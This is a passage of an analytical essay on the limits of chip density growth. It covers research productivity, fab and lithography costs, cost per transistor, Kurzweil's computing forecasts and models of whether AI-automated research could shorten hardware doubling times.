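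Ice River's logic was deliberately simple, consisting of adders and shift registers, which store bits and pass them along a row. Vaire made it with an old 22-nanometre process, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*. The company planned to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. The science publication FirstPrinciples gives a theoretical maximum of 4,000 times the efficiency of ordinary chips, or 12 doublings, and Ice River has achieved about half of one doubling.

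Loss proposes a different kind of reversible hardware that stores each bit in the spin of a single charge carrier in germanium. In simulations at 4 kelvin, a three-bit logic gate uses 4.8 × 10^-21 joules. Even including the more than 300 joules needed to remove each joule of heat at that temperature, the gate would use about a hundredth of the energy of its conventional equivalent at the 10^-17-joule floor. This comparison leaves out the control electronics and error correction. The gate takes 172 nanoseconds, about 400 times as long as one of Rubin's clock cycles, so matching Rubin's speed would require far more gates working in parallel.

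## Does each doubling cost more than the last?

Each doubling costs more than the last, especially in research. Doubling the number of transistors per chip every two years took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Factories and machines have also become more expensive, and only three companies still compete to make the most advanced chips. The doubling time can therefore stay constant only as long as spending can keep growing, unless a new technology replaces the silicon chip.

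### Research effort

In 1997, Moore told Scientific American that advances the industry "used to do relatively casually now take teams of Ph.D.s". Intel expected to spend $2.5 billion on research that year, up from $1.9 billion the year before. Moore estimated the whole industry's research spending at $20 billion to $30 billion.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this change with a simple equation:

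growth rate = research productivity × research effort

The study uses a constant growth rate of 35 percent a year, which means doubling every two years under continuous compounding. It measures research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and dividing the total by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired. Researchers on lower pay count for less, so the measure partly allows for a decline in talent as the industry hires more people.

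Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the rate of doubling stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year. There were 21 or 22 doublings in that period, so each took on average about 14 percent more effort than the one before. If effort stopped growing and this pattern continued, each doubling would take 14 percent longer than the last, and after five doublings the interval would have grown from two years to nearly four.

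Research effort cannot grow like this forever. Keeping up a two-year doubling for the 92 doublings between Rubin and Bremermann's limit would multiply that effort by about 240,000. Moore's figure for 1997 would have paid for roughly half a million researchers at 50,000 dollars each. The same multiplier would turn them into 120 billion researchers, about fifteen times the world's population, so machines would have to do nearly all of the work.

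The size of the increase depends on whose research counts:

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Effort doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Only the share that patents link to semiconductors | 8-fold | 14.5 years |
| The same, with less weight for conglomerates and memory makers | 11-fold | 12.3 years |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 10.3 years |
| All research by chip companies, with less weight for conglomerates | 26-fold | 9.1 years |
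| Intel alone, semiconductor share only | 347-fold | 5.1 years |

The Intel figure is a poor guide because Intel was a young company that did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971. The other rows all show a large increase.

Bloom and colleagues say that chip density doubles, but their data are for transistors per chip. Density has grown more slowly, and its doubling time for NVIDIA's chips has lengthened from about two and a half years to about four. Even if research effort has not increased since 2014, that slowdown means research productivity has fallen 29-fold rather than 18-fold.

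### Is the fall in productivity real?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors per year in 2014 as in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly argues that once chips are 32 million times as dense as in 1970, the next doubling adds far more than the first did, so it is no surprise that it takes 25 times as many researchers.

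This is a fair objection to the claim that researchers have run short of ideas, but it does not help a forecaster who counts in doublings, because the cost of the next doubling has risen under either definition. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

Guzey and colleagues also show how four assumptions could reverse the 18-fold increase. Counting only semiconductor research reduces it to 8-fold, and assuming that half of that research concerns products such as solar cells and sensors reduces it to 4-fold. If the average researcher has also become a quarter as productive because the most talented people moved into software, the increase disappears. If ageing companies have also become half as efficient, ideas have become twice as easy to find. Guzey and colleagues present this as a hypothetical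 exercise and think it extremely unlikely that the effort per doubling stayed constant.

Only the first two assumptions lower the estimate of how much research went into chips. The other two give different reasons why a doubling now takes more research. A company still has to pay for less talented staff and more bureaucracy, so the increase is at least fourfold for a forecast of costs.

The blog Nintil reworked the same data after noticing that Intel dominated them and that they included companies such as Broadcom, which does not manufacture leading-edge chips. When Nintil counted only TSMC and the equipment makers, it found that effort rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. Nintil took this to confirm the lowest estimate in the table, which is also eightfold, but that estimate covers 43 years and Nintil's covers 20, so effort grew about twice as fast by Nintil's measure. Part of the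 difference may be due to TSMC growing from a small company into the industry leader.

### Factories and machines

Under Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. If a factory costs twice as much and chip prices stay the same, the manufacturer has to sell about twice as many chips to pay for it.

Factory costs have risen more slowly than that. In the 1997 interview, Moore mentioned a 2.7-billion-dollar factory in Albuquerque. If costs had doubled every four years, a factory like that would cost about 410 billion by 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* puts leading-edge factories at 20 to 30 billion, which implies a doubling every eight to ten years. Moore noted that people had once worried that few companies could afford even a billion-dollar factory. "Heck, now we all build them," he said, and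 he saw no shortage of capital.

Factories differ in size, so the cost of a fixed capacity is a better measure. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that the buildings and equipment needed to make 50,000 wafers a month cost 16 billion dollars for TSMC's 5-nanometre process and 28 to 30 billion for N2 and A16. At that rate, the cost doubles about every six years. One reason for the increase is that manufacturers could reuse 60 to 70 percent of their equipment at the last major transition, but can reuse much less when they move to gate-all-around transistors and backside power.

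Transistor density rose by about 30 percent from N5 to N3 and 15 percent from N3 to N2, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development*. That is about 50 percent in total, while the cost of capacity rose by 75 to 88 percent, so the investment needed for a given output of transistors rose by about a fifth. Location also affects the cost. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reported an earlier TSMC plan to spend 40 billion dollars in Arizona for 50,000 wafers a month on the older N5 and N3 processes.

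Lithography machines are among the most expensive equipment in chipmaking. The consultancy Simon-Kucher puts the starting price at about 220 million dollars for a current EUV machine and 380 million for a High-NA one, and expects the next generation to cost more than 700 million in the early 2030s. High-NA machines can print lines about 1.7 times finer than current EUV machines, so price has risen roughly in step with resolution.

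Ten High-NA machines are running at four customers. Huang (2026) argues in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* that adoption now depends more on justifying the cost than on the optics. Samsung plans to use the machines in volume production from 2028 and TSMC from 2030, according to 金融界's *单台4亿美元光刻机获新买单* (2026). TSMC had held back because it did not think the productivity gain was worth the price. Larger photomasks, the stencils for the chip's pattern, could raise the machines' output by 40 percent, but TSMC does not expect to use the larger masks in production until 2033.

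Prices can rise without the technology becoming harder to make. ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, was reportedly planning to charge more after AI demand lifted its earnings (Hsiao, 2026, *ASML's rumored move to raise lithography prices sets up rare clash*).

### From a dozen manufacturers to three

Simon-Kucher counts a dozen leading-edge chip manufacturers in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026. Chen (2026) names the three in *ASML lines up Intel, TSMC and Samsung behind 12-inch masks*. TSMC earned 70.2 percent of foundry revenue (the income from making chips for other companies) in the second quarter of 2025, according to Design & Reuse.

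Competition had shortened the doubling time by pushing companies to introduce new generations sooner. Now that only three companies are left, and one is far ahead in sales, they face less pressure to adopt an expensive technology early. TSMC's decision to start using High-NA machines two years after Samsung fits this pattern, although TSMC may also be confident that older machines can do the job.

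### Does a transistor still get cheaper?

Moore's original argument relied on components getting cheaper. The cost per transistor used to fall by about 30% with each generation, but at a 2023 conference, Google's Milind Shah presented data showing that this had ended with the 28-nanometre generation, which entered mass production around 2012. Semiconductor Digest published Shah's conclusion and noted that the chip executive Zvi Or-Bach had reached the same one in 2014.

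PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* questions Google's claim, and wafer prices give some reason to doubt it. A wafer cost 2,000 dollars on TSMC's 90-nanometre process in 2004 and 3,000 on its 28-nanometre process in 2014, according to HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*. NVIDIA's chips became roughly ten times as dense in that decade, so the price per transistor fell to about a seventh. A 3-nanometre wafer now costs about 20,000 dollars, nearly seven times the 28-nanometre price. But NVIDIA's Rubin is about 16 times as dense as its 28-nanometre chips, so the price per transistor has still fallen by more than half. On these figures, it halved every three and a half years before 2014 and every nine or ten years since.

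The calculation treats every transistor on the wafer as usable. In practice, defects ruin a larger share of the largest chips, which may explain part of the difference from Shah's result. Both calculations show that the old rate of decline has ended.

For the newest process, even the direction depends on whose price is right. PhoneArena reports that a 2-nanometre wafer costs 22,000 to 24,000 dollars, TrendForce gives nearly 27,000 for Apple, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* gives up to 30,000. With a 15 percent gain in density over 3 nanometres, these prices imply:

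| Price of a 2-nanometre wafer | Increase over 3 nanometres | Change in price per transistor |
|---|---|---|
| $22,000 | 10% | −4% |
| $24,000 | 20% | +4% |
| $27,000 | 35% | +17% |
| $30,000 | 50% | +30% |

The $45,000 in the title is a rumoured price for A16. If it is correct, customers will pay 50 percent more for A16 than for N2 and get only 7 to 10 percent more density, though the chips will also be faster and more efficient.

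Bajarin goes further than Shah. In his model, a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 with the 5-nanometre process and about $11 with A16. He considers the upward trend more reliable than the exact figures, which he pieced together from many sources.

All of these prices include TSMC's profit. At its gross margin of 66.4 percent, a wafer that sells for 30,000 dollars costs about 10,000 dollars to make, or somewhat more if it is an N2 wafer, because N2 has lowered the average margin. TSMC could therefore make the price per transistor fall again for a while just by charging less.

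When new transistors are no cheaper than old ones, customers have less reason to use them for everything. Designers can split a processor into several smaller chips, called chiplets, and use the newest process only for the parts that benefit most. The whole product is then less dense than the newest process allows. Asked about shrinking density gains, TSMC's Kevin Zhang pointed to power efficiency, which he said still improves by about 30 percent per generation. If a generation takes two to three years, efficiency doubles every five to eight years.

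### How long can AI demand pay?

AI companies can easily afford more expensive transistors. At Bajarin's 5.40 dollars per billion, the 80 billion transistors in NVIDIA's H100 cost about 430 dollars, little more than 1 percent of the chip's 34,000-dollar price. Doubling the cost per transistor would hardly affect the buyer. Bajarin thinks that without AI, rising costs would have limited progress at the leading edge much more severely.

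Total spending is also rising quickly. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports a growth rate that would double TSMC's revenue in less than two years, while the cost of capacity takes about six years to double. 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026) reports that the company had third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion and capital investments of $13.8 billion. Its operating profit was about twice that investment. High-performance computing, which includes AI, brought in 68 percent of revenue.

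This growth has to slow eventually. If TSMC's revenue kept growing by 44 percent a year, it would match the output of today's world economy, roughly 120 trillion dollars, in about 18 years. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reports that Asian chip shares fell sharply in October 2026 over fears that AI companies could not keep financing their data centres. TSMC replied that it had checked its customers' finances and power supplies, and that the chip shortage would get worse in 2027. TSMC has an interest in saying so, but it is also investing 60 to 64 billion dollars of its own money this year.

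Even if demand for computing holds up, the money does not have to go toward denser chips, because a company that needs more computing can buy more of the same chips. Besides investing in its newest processes, TSMC is adding three factories for N3, which entered production years ago. These factories will increase the world's supply of computing without increasing computing power per litre.

### Can a new technology take over?

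Kurzweil and others accept that every technology runs into diminishing returns, but argue that a new one then takes over. Growth within one technology follows an S-curve. In the simplest version, if n is the current level and N is the ceiling,

growth rate = a × (1 − n/N)

where a is the initial growth rate. Growth is almost exponential while n is small, and halfway to the ceiling the rate has fallen by half. If a successor with a much higher ceiling is ready by then, the combined curve can stay close to exponential.

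Density growth in NVIDIA's chips has already slowed to about 63 percent of its earlier rate. By the formula, Rubin's density would then be 37 or 38 percent of the ceiling, or about 1.4 doublings below it. Two growth rates are weak evidence for a ceiling, but SemiWiki's estimate of the practical limit also leaves only about three doublings from Rubin.

Kurzweil's evidence is a graph of how much computing a thousand dollars bought during the twentieth century. It covers mechanical calculators, relays (switches moved by electromagnets), valves (glass tubes that control a current in a vacuum), single transistors and chips. The amount grew by a factor of about 10^14, which is 46 to 47 doublings, or one every 2.1 years on average. So even this record across five technologies doesn't support an 18-month doubling time. The graph also measures computing per dollar, not per litre.

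New technologies did replace earlier ones in computing. Guzey and colleagues point out that someone studying gears, relays or valves could not have known that transistors would make them obsolete, so we can't predict how computing as a whole will develop by studying one technology. They add that there is no evidence that the number of gears, relays or valves ever grew exponentially. If it did not, chips are the only computing technology whose component count we have seen double steadily for decades, and we have no example of a successor continuing those doublings.

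The record is also short. Valves replaced relays in the 1940s, transistors replaced valves in the 1950s, and chips began to replace single transistors in the 1960s. The last step kept the transistor and changed only how manufacturers made and connected it, so computers have used the same basic switch for more than sixty years. Each successor also had buyers before it took over. Radios and telephone networks used valves, hearing aids used transistors, and Moore recalled that most early chips went into expensive machines such as Minuteman missiles.

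Most of the present candidates, including stacked transistors, channels a few atoms thick and reversible logic, would extend the use of transistors instead of replacing them. Loss's germanium spins would be a new kind of switch, but they are slow, and the published gate is only a simulation. Quantum computers can solve certain problems in far fewer steps, but they can't replace denser chips for ordinary computing.

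New technologies may not reduce the overall research effort needed for progress, either. Bloom and colleagues applied their method to the whole American economy, where new industries could offset slowing progress in older ones. They found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Guzey and colleagues reject this result because economic statistics miss much of the value of innovations such as the internet.

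SemiAnalysis says the chip industry gets "small incremental gains" from massive research efforts, but also that the industry has a long history of proving sceptics wrong. Engineers have usually done so by finding another way to improve the silicon transistor, and TSMC's announced processes up to 2029 still use silicon transistors.

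## What happens to forecasts when the doubling time lengthens?

Even a slight lengthening of the doubling time adds centuries or millennia to a long forecast, yet it is hard to detect in ten or twenty years of data. If the first doubling takes 18 months and each one after that takes 5 percent longer than the last, 100 doublings take about 3,900 years instead of 150. AI progress has not slowed in step with chip density, because companies have spent more on computing and redesigned their chips and software. Some writers expect AI to take over hardware research and shorten the doubling time, but building and testing new hardware would still take time.

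### A doubling time that grows

Suppose the first doubling takes a time τ and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. The waits are τ, τr, τr² and so on, and n of them add up to

total time = τ(r^n − 1)/(r − 1)

The table starts from a doubling time of 18 months.

| Slowing per doubling | Time for 100 doublings | Length of the 100th | Doublings in the first 10 years | Doublings in the first 150 years |
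|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 150 years | 1.5 years | 6.7 | 100 |
| 1% | 256 years | 4 years | 6.5 | 70 |
| 2% | 468 years | 11 years | 6.3 | 55 |
| 5% | 3,915 years | 188 years | 5.9 | 37 |

With 5 percent slowing, the last doubling alone takes longer than all 100 do at a constant rate. Solving the formula for growth after a time t gives

growth = (1 + t(r − 1)/τ)^(log 2/log r)

If each doubling takes a fixed percentage longer than the last, computing power grows as a power of time rather than exponentially. At 5 percent, the exponent is about 14, so in the long run each doubling of the elapsed time brings only about 14 more doublings of computing power.

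Growth in transistor density in NVIDIA's large processors has slowed even more than this. The doubling time rose from 2.3 years in the 2000s to 3.8 years since 2020, with about six doublings in between, so each took roughly 8 percent longer than the last. Rubin is 11 doublings below Kumar's limit for the smallest transistor. At a constant 3.8 years per doubling, density would reach that limit in about 2068. If each doubling continued to take 8 percent longer than the last, it would get there in about 2089. With the same slowing, the 92 doublings between Rubin and Bremermann's limit would take some 56,000 years. Three growth rates from one company can't support a forecast that long, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on assuming a constant rate.

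### Curves that level off

However much the doublings slow in this model, the quantity eventually reaches any target. An S-curve that levels off below the target never does. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper on the mathematics of self-accelerating progress, uses the same simple S-curve as the estimate of a ceiling for NVIDIA's chips: the growth rate falls steadily as a quantity A approaches its ceiling K. Solving its equation shows how far A has fallen behind an exponential that started out along the same path:

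shortfall in doublings = log2(1/(1 − A/K))

At a tenth of the ceiling, the shortfall is 0.15 doublings. It reaches one doubling at half the ceiling and 3.3 at nine-tenths. Chips made on the same 7-nanometre process differ in density by 1.3 doublings, and the shortfall doesn't reach that size until about 60 percent of the ceiling. A forecaster could detect the bend sooner by following a consistent series of chips, but data from far below the ceiling contain almost no information about its height.

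The same problem arises when the doubling time lengthens slowly. A quantity that starts out doubling every 18 months grows 102-fold in ten years if the doubling time stays constant, 80-fold if each doubling takes 2 percent longer than the one before, and 60-fold if each takes 5 percent longer. After twenty years, the 2 percent slowing leaves the quantity 1.4 doublings short of the constant-rate forecast, about the same as the spread among the 7-nanometre chips. A forecaster who assumed a constant rate would still have a fairly good record by then, but their predicted date for reaching 100 doublings would be more than 300 years too early.

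### Kurzweil's forecasts of computing per dollar

Over shorter periods, the initial doubling time affects the forecast more than gradual slowing does. Computing power per volume grows 102-fold in ten years if it doubles every 18 months, but only 16-fold if it doubles every two and a half years. Over twenty years, the forecast using the faster rate is 40 times as high as the one using the slower rate.

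We can check Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of how much computing 1,000 dollars would buy because he gave dates for them. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. He found that speed per dollar had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

Kurzweil's explanation was a feedback loop. Computing power depends on knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power multiplied by spending. With constant spending, this gives ordinary exponential growth. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially. (The general formula in the essay contains an algebra error and gives an exponential of time squared, which grows more slowly.) Kurzweil fitted this formula to the data:

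calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

It implies a doubling time of about 14 months in 2001, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2049. Each doubling takes about 1 percent less time than the last, whereas in the first table the doublings take longer and longer.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs two later forecasts from Kurzweil's 2005 book, that $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10^26 by the mid-2040s. Going from the first to the second would require 30 doublings in roughly 13 years, or one every five months.

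The recomputed dates start from Epoch AI's average for AI chips sold at the end of 2025, which corresponds to 1.75 × 10^14 eight-bit operations per second for 1,000 dollars. The table uses doubling times of 1.7 years, measured since 2023, and 2.5 years, from Epoch AI's longer overview.

| Level forecast | Kurzweil's date | At 1.7 years | At 2.5 years | At 1.7 years, each doubling 5% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
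| 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 (one human brain) | 2023 | 2038 | 2043 | 2039 |
| 10^17 for $1,000 | early 2030s | 2042 | 2049 | 2045 |
| 2 × 10^16 for one cent | 2037 | 2066 | 2085 | 2099 |
| 10^26 for $1,000 | mid-2040s | 2092 | 2124 | 2221 |
| 2 × 10^26 for $1,000 (all human brains) | 2049 | 2094 | 2126 | 2232 |
| 2 × 10^26 for one cent | 2059 | 2122 | 2168 | 2532 |

For the nearest target, the 5 percent slowing adds only one or two years. For the most distant one it adds four centuries.

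The forecast for 2023 failed. The post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* lists chips available that year that delivered between 5 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^14 operations per second per 1,000 dollars. The forecast was 155 times higher than the best of these. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) likewise finds that even Kurzweil's own later data fell two orders of magnitude short of the forecast. Rubin does better because it can use four-bit numbers. If it costs 40,000 dollars, roughly the price of the previous generation, 1,000 dollars buys about 1.25 × 10^15 four-bit operations per second. That is a sixteenth of the forecast for 2023 and about a ninetieth of the formula's value for 2026.

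Kurzweil's forecast would have been much more accurate with a constant 18-month doubling time. Starting from the formula's value for 2001, that rate predicts 1.2 × 10^14 for 2023, almost exactly what the best chip delivered. But the match depends on counting eight-bit operations at a peak speed that assumes the chip can skip some multiplications by zero.

Some forecasts are too low. *Halfway to the Singularity* gives 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second for $1,000 as the most likely range for 2045, but by this estimate Rubin has already reached the bottom of that range.

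Kurzweil also forecast in 2005 that by the early 2030s, annual spending of a trillion dollars would add 10^26 calculations per second of new computing each year. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers of the AI chips in Epoch AI's data spent 60 billion dollars, adding capacity at a yearly rate of about 4 × 10^22 eight-bit operations per second. Sales of AI computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the capacity added each year would reach 10^26 in about 2034, slightly later than Kurzweil forecast. But with performance per dollar rising 49 percent a year, buyers would then have to spend about 20 trillion dollars a year, or a sixth of today's world economy.

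### Why AI progress did not slow with chips

Most of the recent growth in AI computing came from higher spending. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch AI's data rose 16-fold after inflation, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Together they raised the computing power sold per quarter about 40-fold, or 5.3 doublings, four of them from spending.

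The figures for training leading AI models show the same pattern. Epoch AI reports that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth in training computation. If spending stopped rising, training computation would double every 1.7 years instead of every 5.2 months.

Chip designers have also found ways to get more from each transistor. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by NVIDIA's chief scientist, showed that the peak speed of a single chip running AI models had grown 1,000-fold in ten years, or ten doublings. Better manufacturing processes contributed a factor of only 2.5, or 1.3 doublings. The table breaks down the rest and adds the gains from spending and software.

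| Source of growth | Recent gain | Why it can run out |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on training | 3.5-fold a year | budgets and, eventually, the size of the economy |
| Shorter numbers | 16-fold in ten years | two halvings remain between four bits and one |
| Complex instructions | 12.5-fold in ten years | little overhead remains to remove |
| Skipping zeros | 2-fold in ten years | models need some numbers that are not zero |
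| Manufacturing process | 2.5-fold in ten years | atomic size, heat and cost |
| Software on an unchanged chip | up to 2.5-fold in two and a half years | limit poorly known |

Shorter numbers help so much because a multiplier's size and energy use grow roughly with the square of the number of bits. In Dally's figures, an eight-bit multiplication uses 0.2 picojoules and a 32-bit floating-point multiplication uses 3.7, about 18 times as much.

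Complex instructions save energy by doing more work per instruction. Fetching and decoding an instruction uses about 30 picojoules, 20 times as much as a simple 16-bit multiply-and-add. If one instruction covers a whole block of matrix arithmetic, this overhead falls to 16 percent of the energy used by the arithmetic. Eliminating the remaining overhead would save only about 14 percent of the total energy.

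Engineers have not exhausted these methods. A small test chip that Dally described performs 9.6 × 10^13 four-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues' typical limit for conventional circuits is about 50 times higher, so between five and six doublings remain. Dally also proposes storing numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. With four bits, this reduces the largest rounding error from 33 percent to 9 percent.

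Growth in spending could end much sooner. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending grows fourfold a year. At that rate, Anthropic's annual computing bill would equal the world's present annual economic output in less than six years.

Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that better algorithms let a model reach the same ability with less computation. Measures of operations per second don't include this gain, so a forecaster who looks only at chip density would underestimate AI progress. Inferring chip density from AI progress would lead a forecaster to overestimate the density.

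### Could AI shorten the doubling time?

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff argued in 1985 that AI could reverse the slowdown. Suppose AI systems do the research that doubles computing speed, and that they run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling takes two years, the researchers then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next, then six months, and so on. In the formula for a changing doubling time, r is now one half. Even an infinite number of doublings takes only

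total time = τ/(1 − r) = 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 years

Hutter quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 version of the argument and points out that, if it is valid, Moore's law predicts its own breakdown through acceleration instead of the slowdown people usually expect.

Falling research productivity does not by itself refute this. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that each doubling takes about 14 percent more research effort than the last. If researchers also become twice as fast with each doubling, then each doubling takes 1.14/2, or 0.57, times as long as the last (r = 0.57), and the total time is still less than five years.

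The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the total wait can be finite without exponential improvement. According to Ord, it is enough for the nth generation of machines to be n² times as fast as the first. The waits are then 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.6 times the first wait. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which have no finite sum.

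In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) assumed that computing speed grows exponentially with the time researchers experience rather than with calendar time. Both assumptions fit past data equally well because human researchers have always run at the same speed. If researchers become programs running on the chips they design, faster chips give them more experienced time per calendar year. When computers are 64 times as fast, a technical impasse of ten experienced years lasts eight calendar weeks. But the argument also depends on fast robots to build and test things, and on customers and investors who think as fast as the researchers. Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and offered it only as an illustration.

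Yudkowsky also doubted that faster computers did much for human chip designers. He thought that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future might shorten an 18-month doubling to 17 months, because computing power did not limit their work. A commenter objected that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on ten-year-old computers. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could connect many of them, but acknowledged that simulating the physics of new manufacturing methods might be harder.

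History supports Yudkowsky's doubt. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites an older feedback loop, in which better chips power better chip-design tools. For decades, engineers have used each generation of computers to design the next, yet density has taken longer and longer to double. The paper argues that AI could differ from earlier tools by replacing people in a growing share of the work, with each advance speeding up more of the process.

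There is still little evidence of this in hardware. Dally's team generated its test chip with an automated design tool, but a person still had to choose what to build. Ord's examples of AI already contributing to AI research are in software: better training algorithms, faster matrix multiplication, code and automated experiments. AI could probably speed up chip design before it speeds up manufacturing, since a new design for an existing process doesn't need a new factory. Design has supplied most of the recent gains in AI chips, but some of its methods are close to their limits.

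### What sets the pace?

Faster researchers can shorten only the research part of each doubling. Suppose a two-year doubling consists of one year of research and one year of building and testing, and only the research time halves with each doubling. The doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, but never less than one year. The 92 doublings to Bremermann's limit would take 94 years, about half the 184 years they would take at a constant two years each.

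Each feedback loop has its own delay. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training a leading AI model takes about three months and expects chip production to have the longest delay. Building a gigawatt data centre takes about two years, according to Epoch AI. TSMC announced its A14 process in 2025 and plans volume production in 2028. After a process enters production, output grows gradually, as it has for TSMC's N2. Ord expects that designing a successor to EUV lithography would take decades. AI might shorten all of these delays, but on Solomonoff's schedule the eighth doubling of computing speed would take less than six days, including the time to build any new machines and factories it required.

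Ord calls the time for one trip around a feedback loop its generation time, and distinguishes it from the doubling time:

doubling time = generation time / log2(growth per generation)

The doubling time can fall toward zero if each generation brings a larger gain than the last, even if generations always take a year. Growth then accelerates without ever becoming infinite on a particular date. For that, the generation time itself must fall toward zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Ord thinks this highly unlikely and expects four phases instead:

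1. People do the research, and AI capability grows exponentially at about today's pace.
2. AI does more and more of the research, generations get shorter, and the growth rate rises.
3. Generations can't get any shorter, so growth is exponential again, but faster than in the first phase.
4. Progress nears a ceiling and levels off.

The third phase assumes that every generation improves the system by the same percentage. If each generation adds only a fixed amount, growth is linear.

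Economic models can give more dramatic results. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simple simulation in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of the research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Ord objects that such models treat feedback as continuous and so leave out the time each generation takes. Early measurements could not settle the disagreement, because whether growth becomes infinite depends on its entire future course. Monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 percent, for example, would show acceleration but not a date at which growth becomes infinite.

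A ceiling on hardware could end the process early, whichever model is right. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's 2025 note for Forethought estimated the room left in each loop, in factors of ten:

| Source of progress | Factors of ten left | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Chip technology, current methods | about 2 | 7 |
| Chip technology, near the Landauer limit | about 6 in total | 20 |
| Software | about 13 | 43 |
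| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 | 17 |
| Chip production, using all the Sun's energy | about 9 more | 30 more |

The software figure is the least certain. Davidson and colleagues estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes 10^24 operations and guessed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29, a gap of five factors of ten if an operation is equally useful in both. They added four to twelve more factors of ten because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution did not produce the best possible brain. Thirteen is the midpoint of the resulting range of nine to seventeen. The production figure is based on the assumptions that AI chips could use 100 times their present share of electricity and that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures.

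Only the chip-technology rows bear directly on computing per litre, and they allow 7 to 20 doublings, compared with the 92 between Rubin and Bremermann's limit. Reversible computing could raise the ceiling. On Solomonoff's schedule, the first seven of 20 doublings would take almost the whole four years and the remaining 13 would take eleven days. If each doubling took at least a year, all 20 would take at least 20 years. Software has more than twice as much room to improve, and its improvement cycle takes months instead of years, so AI could advance rapidly while computing per litre hardly changed.
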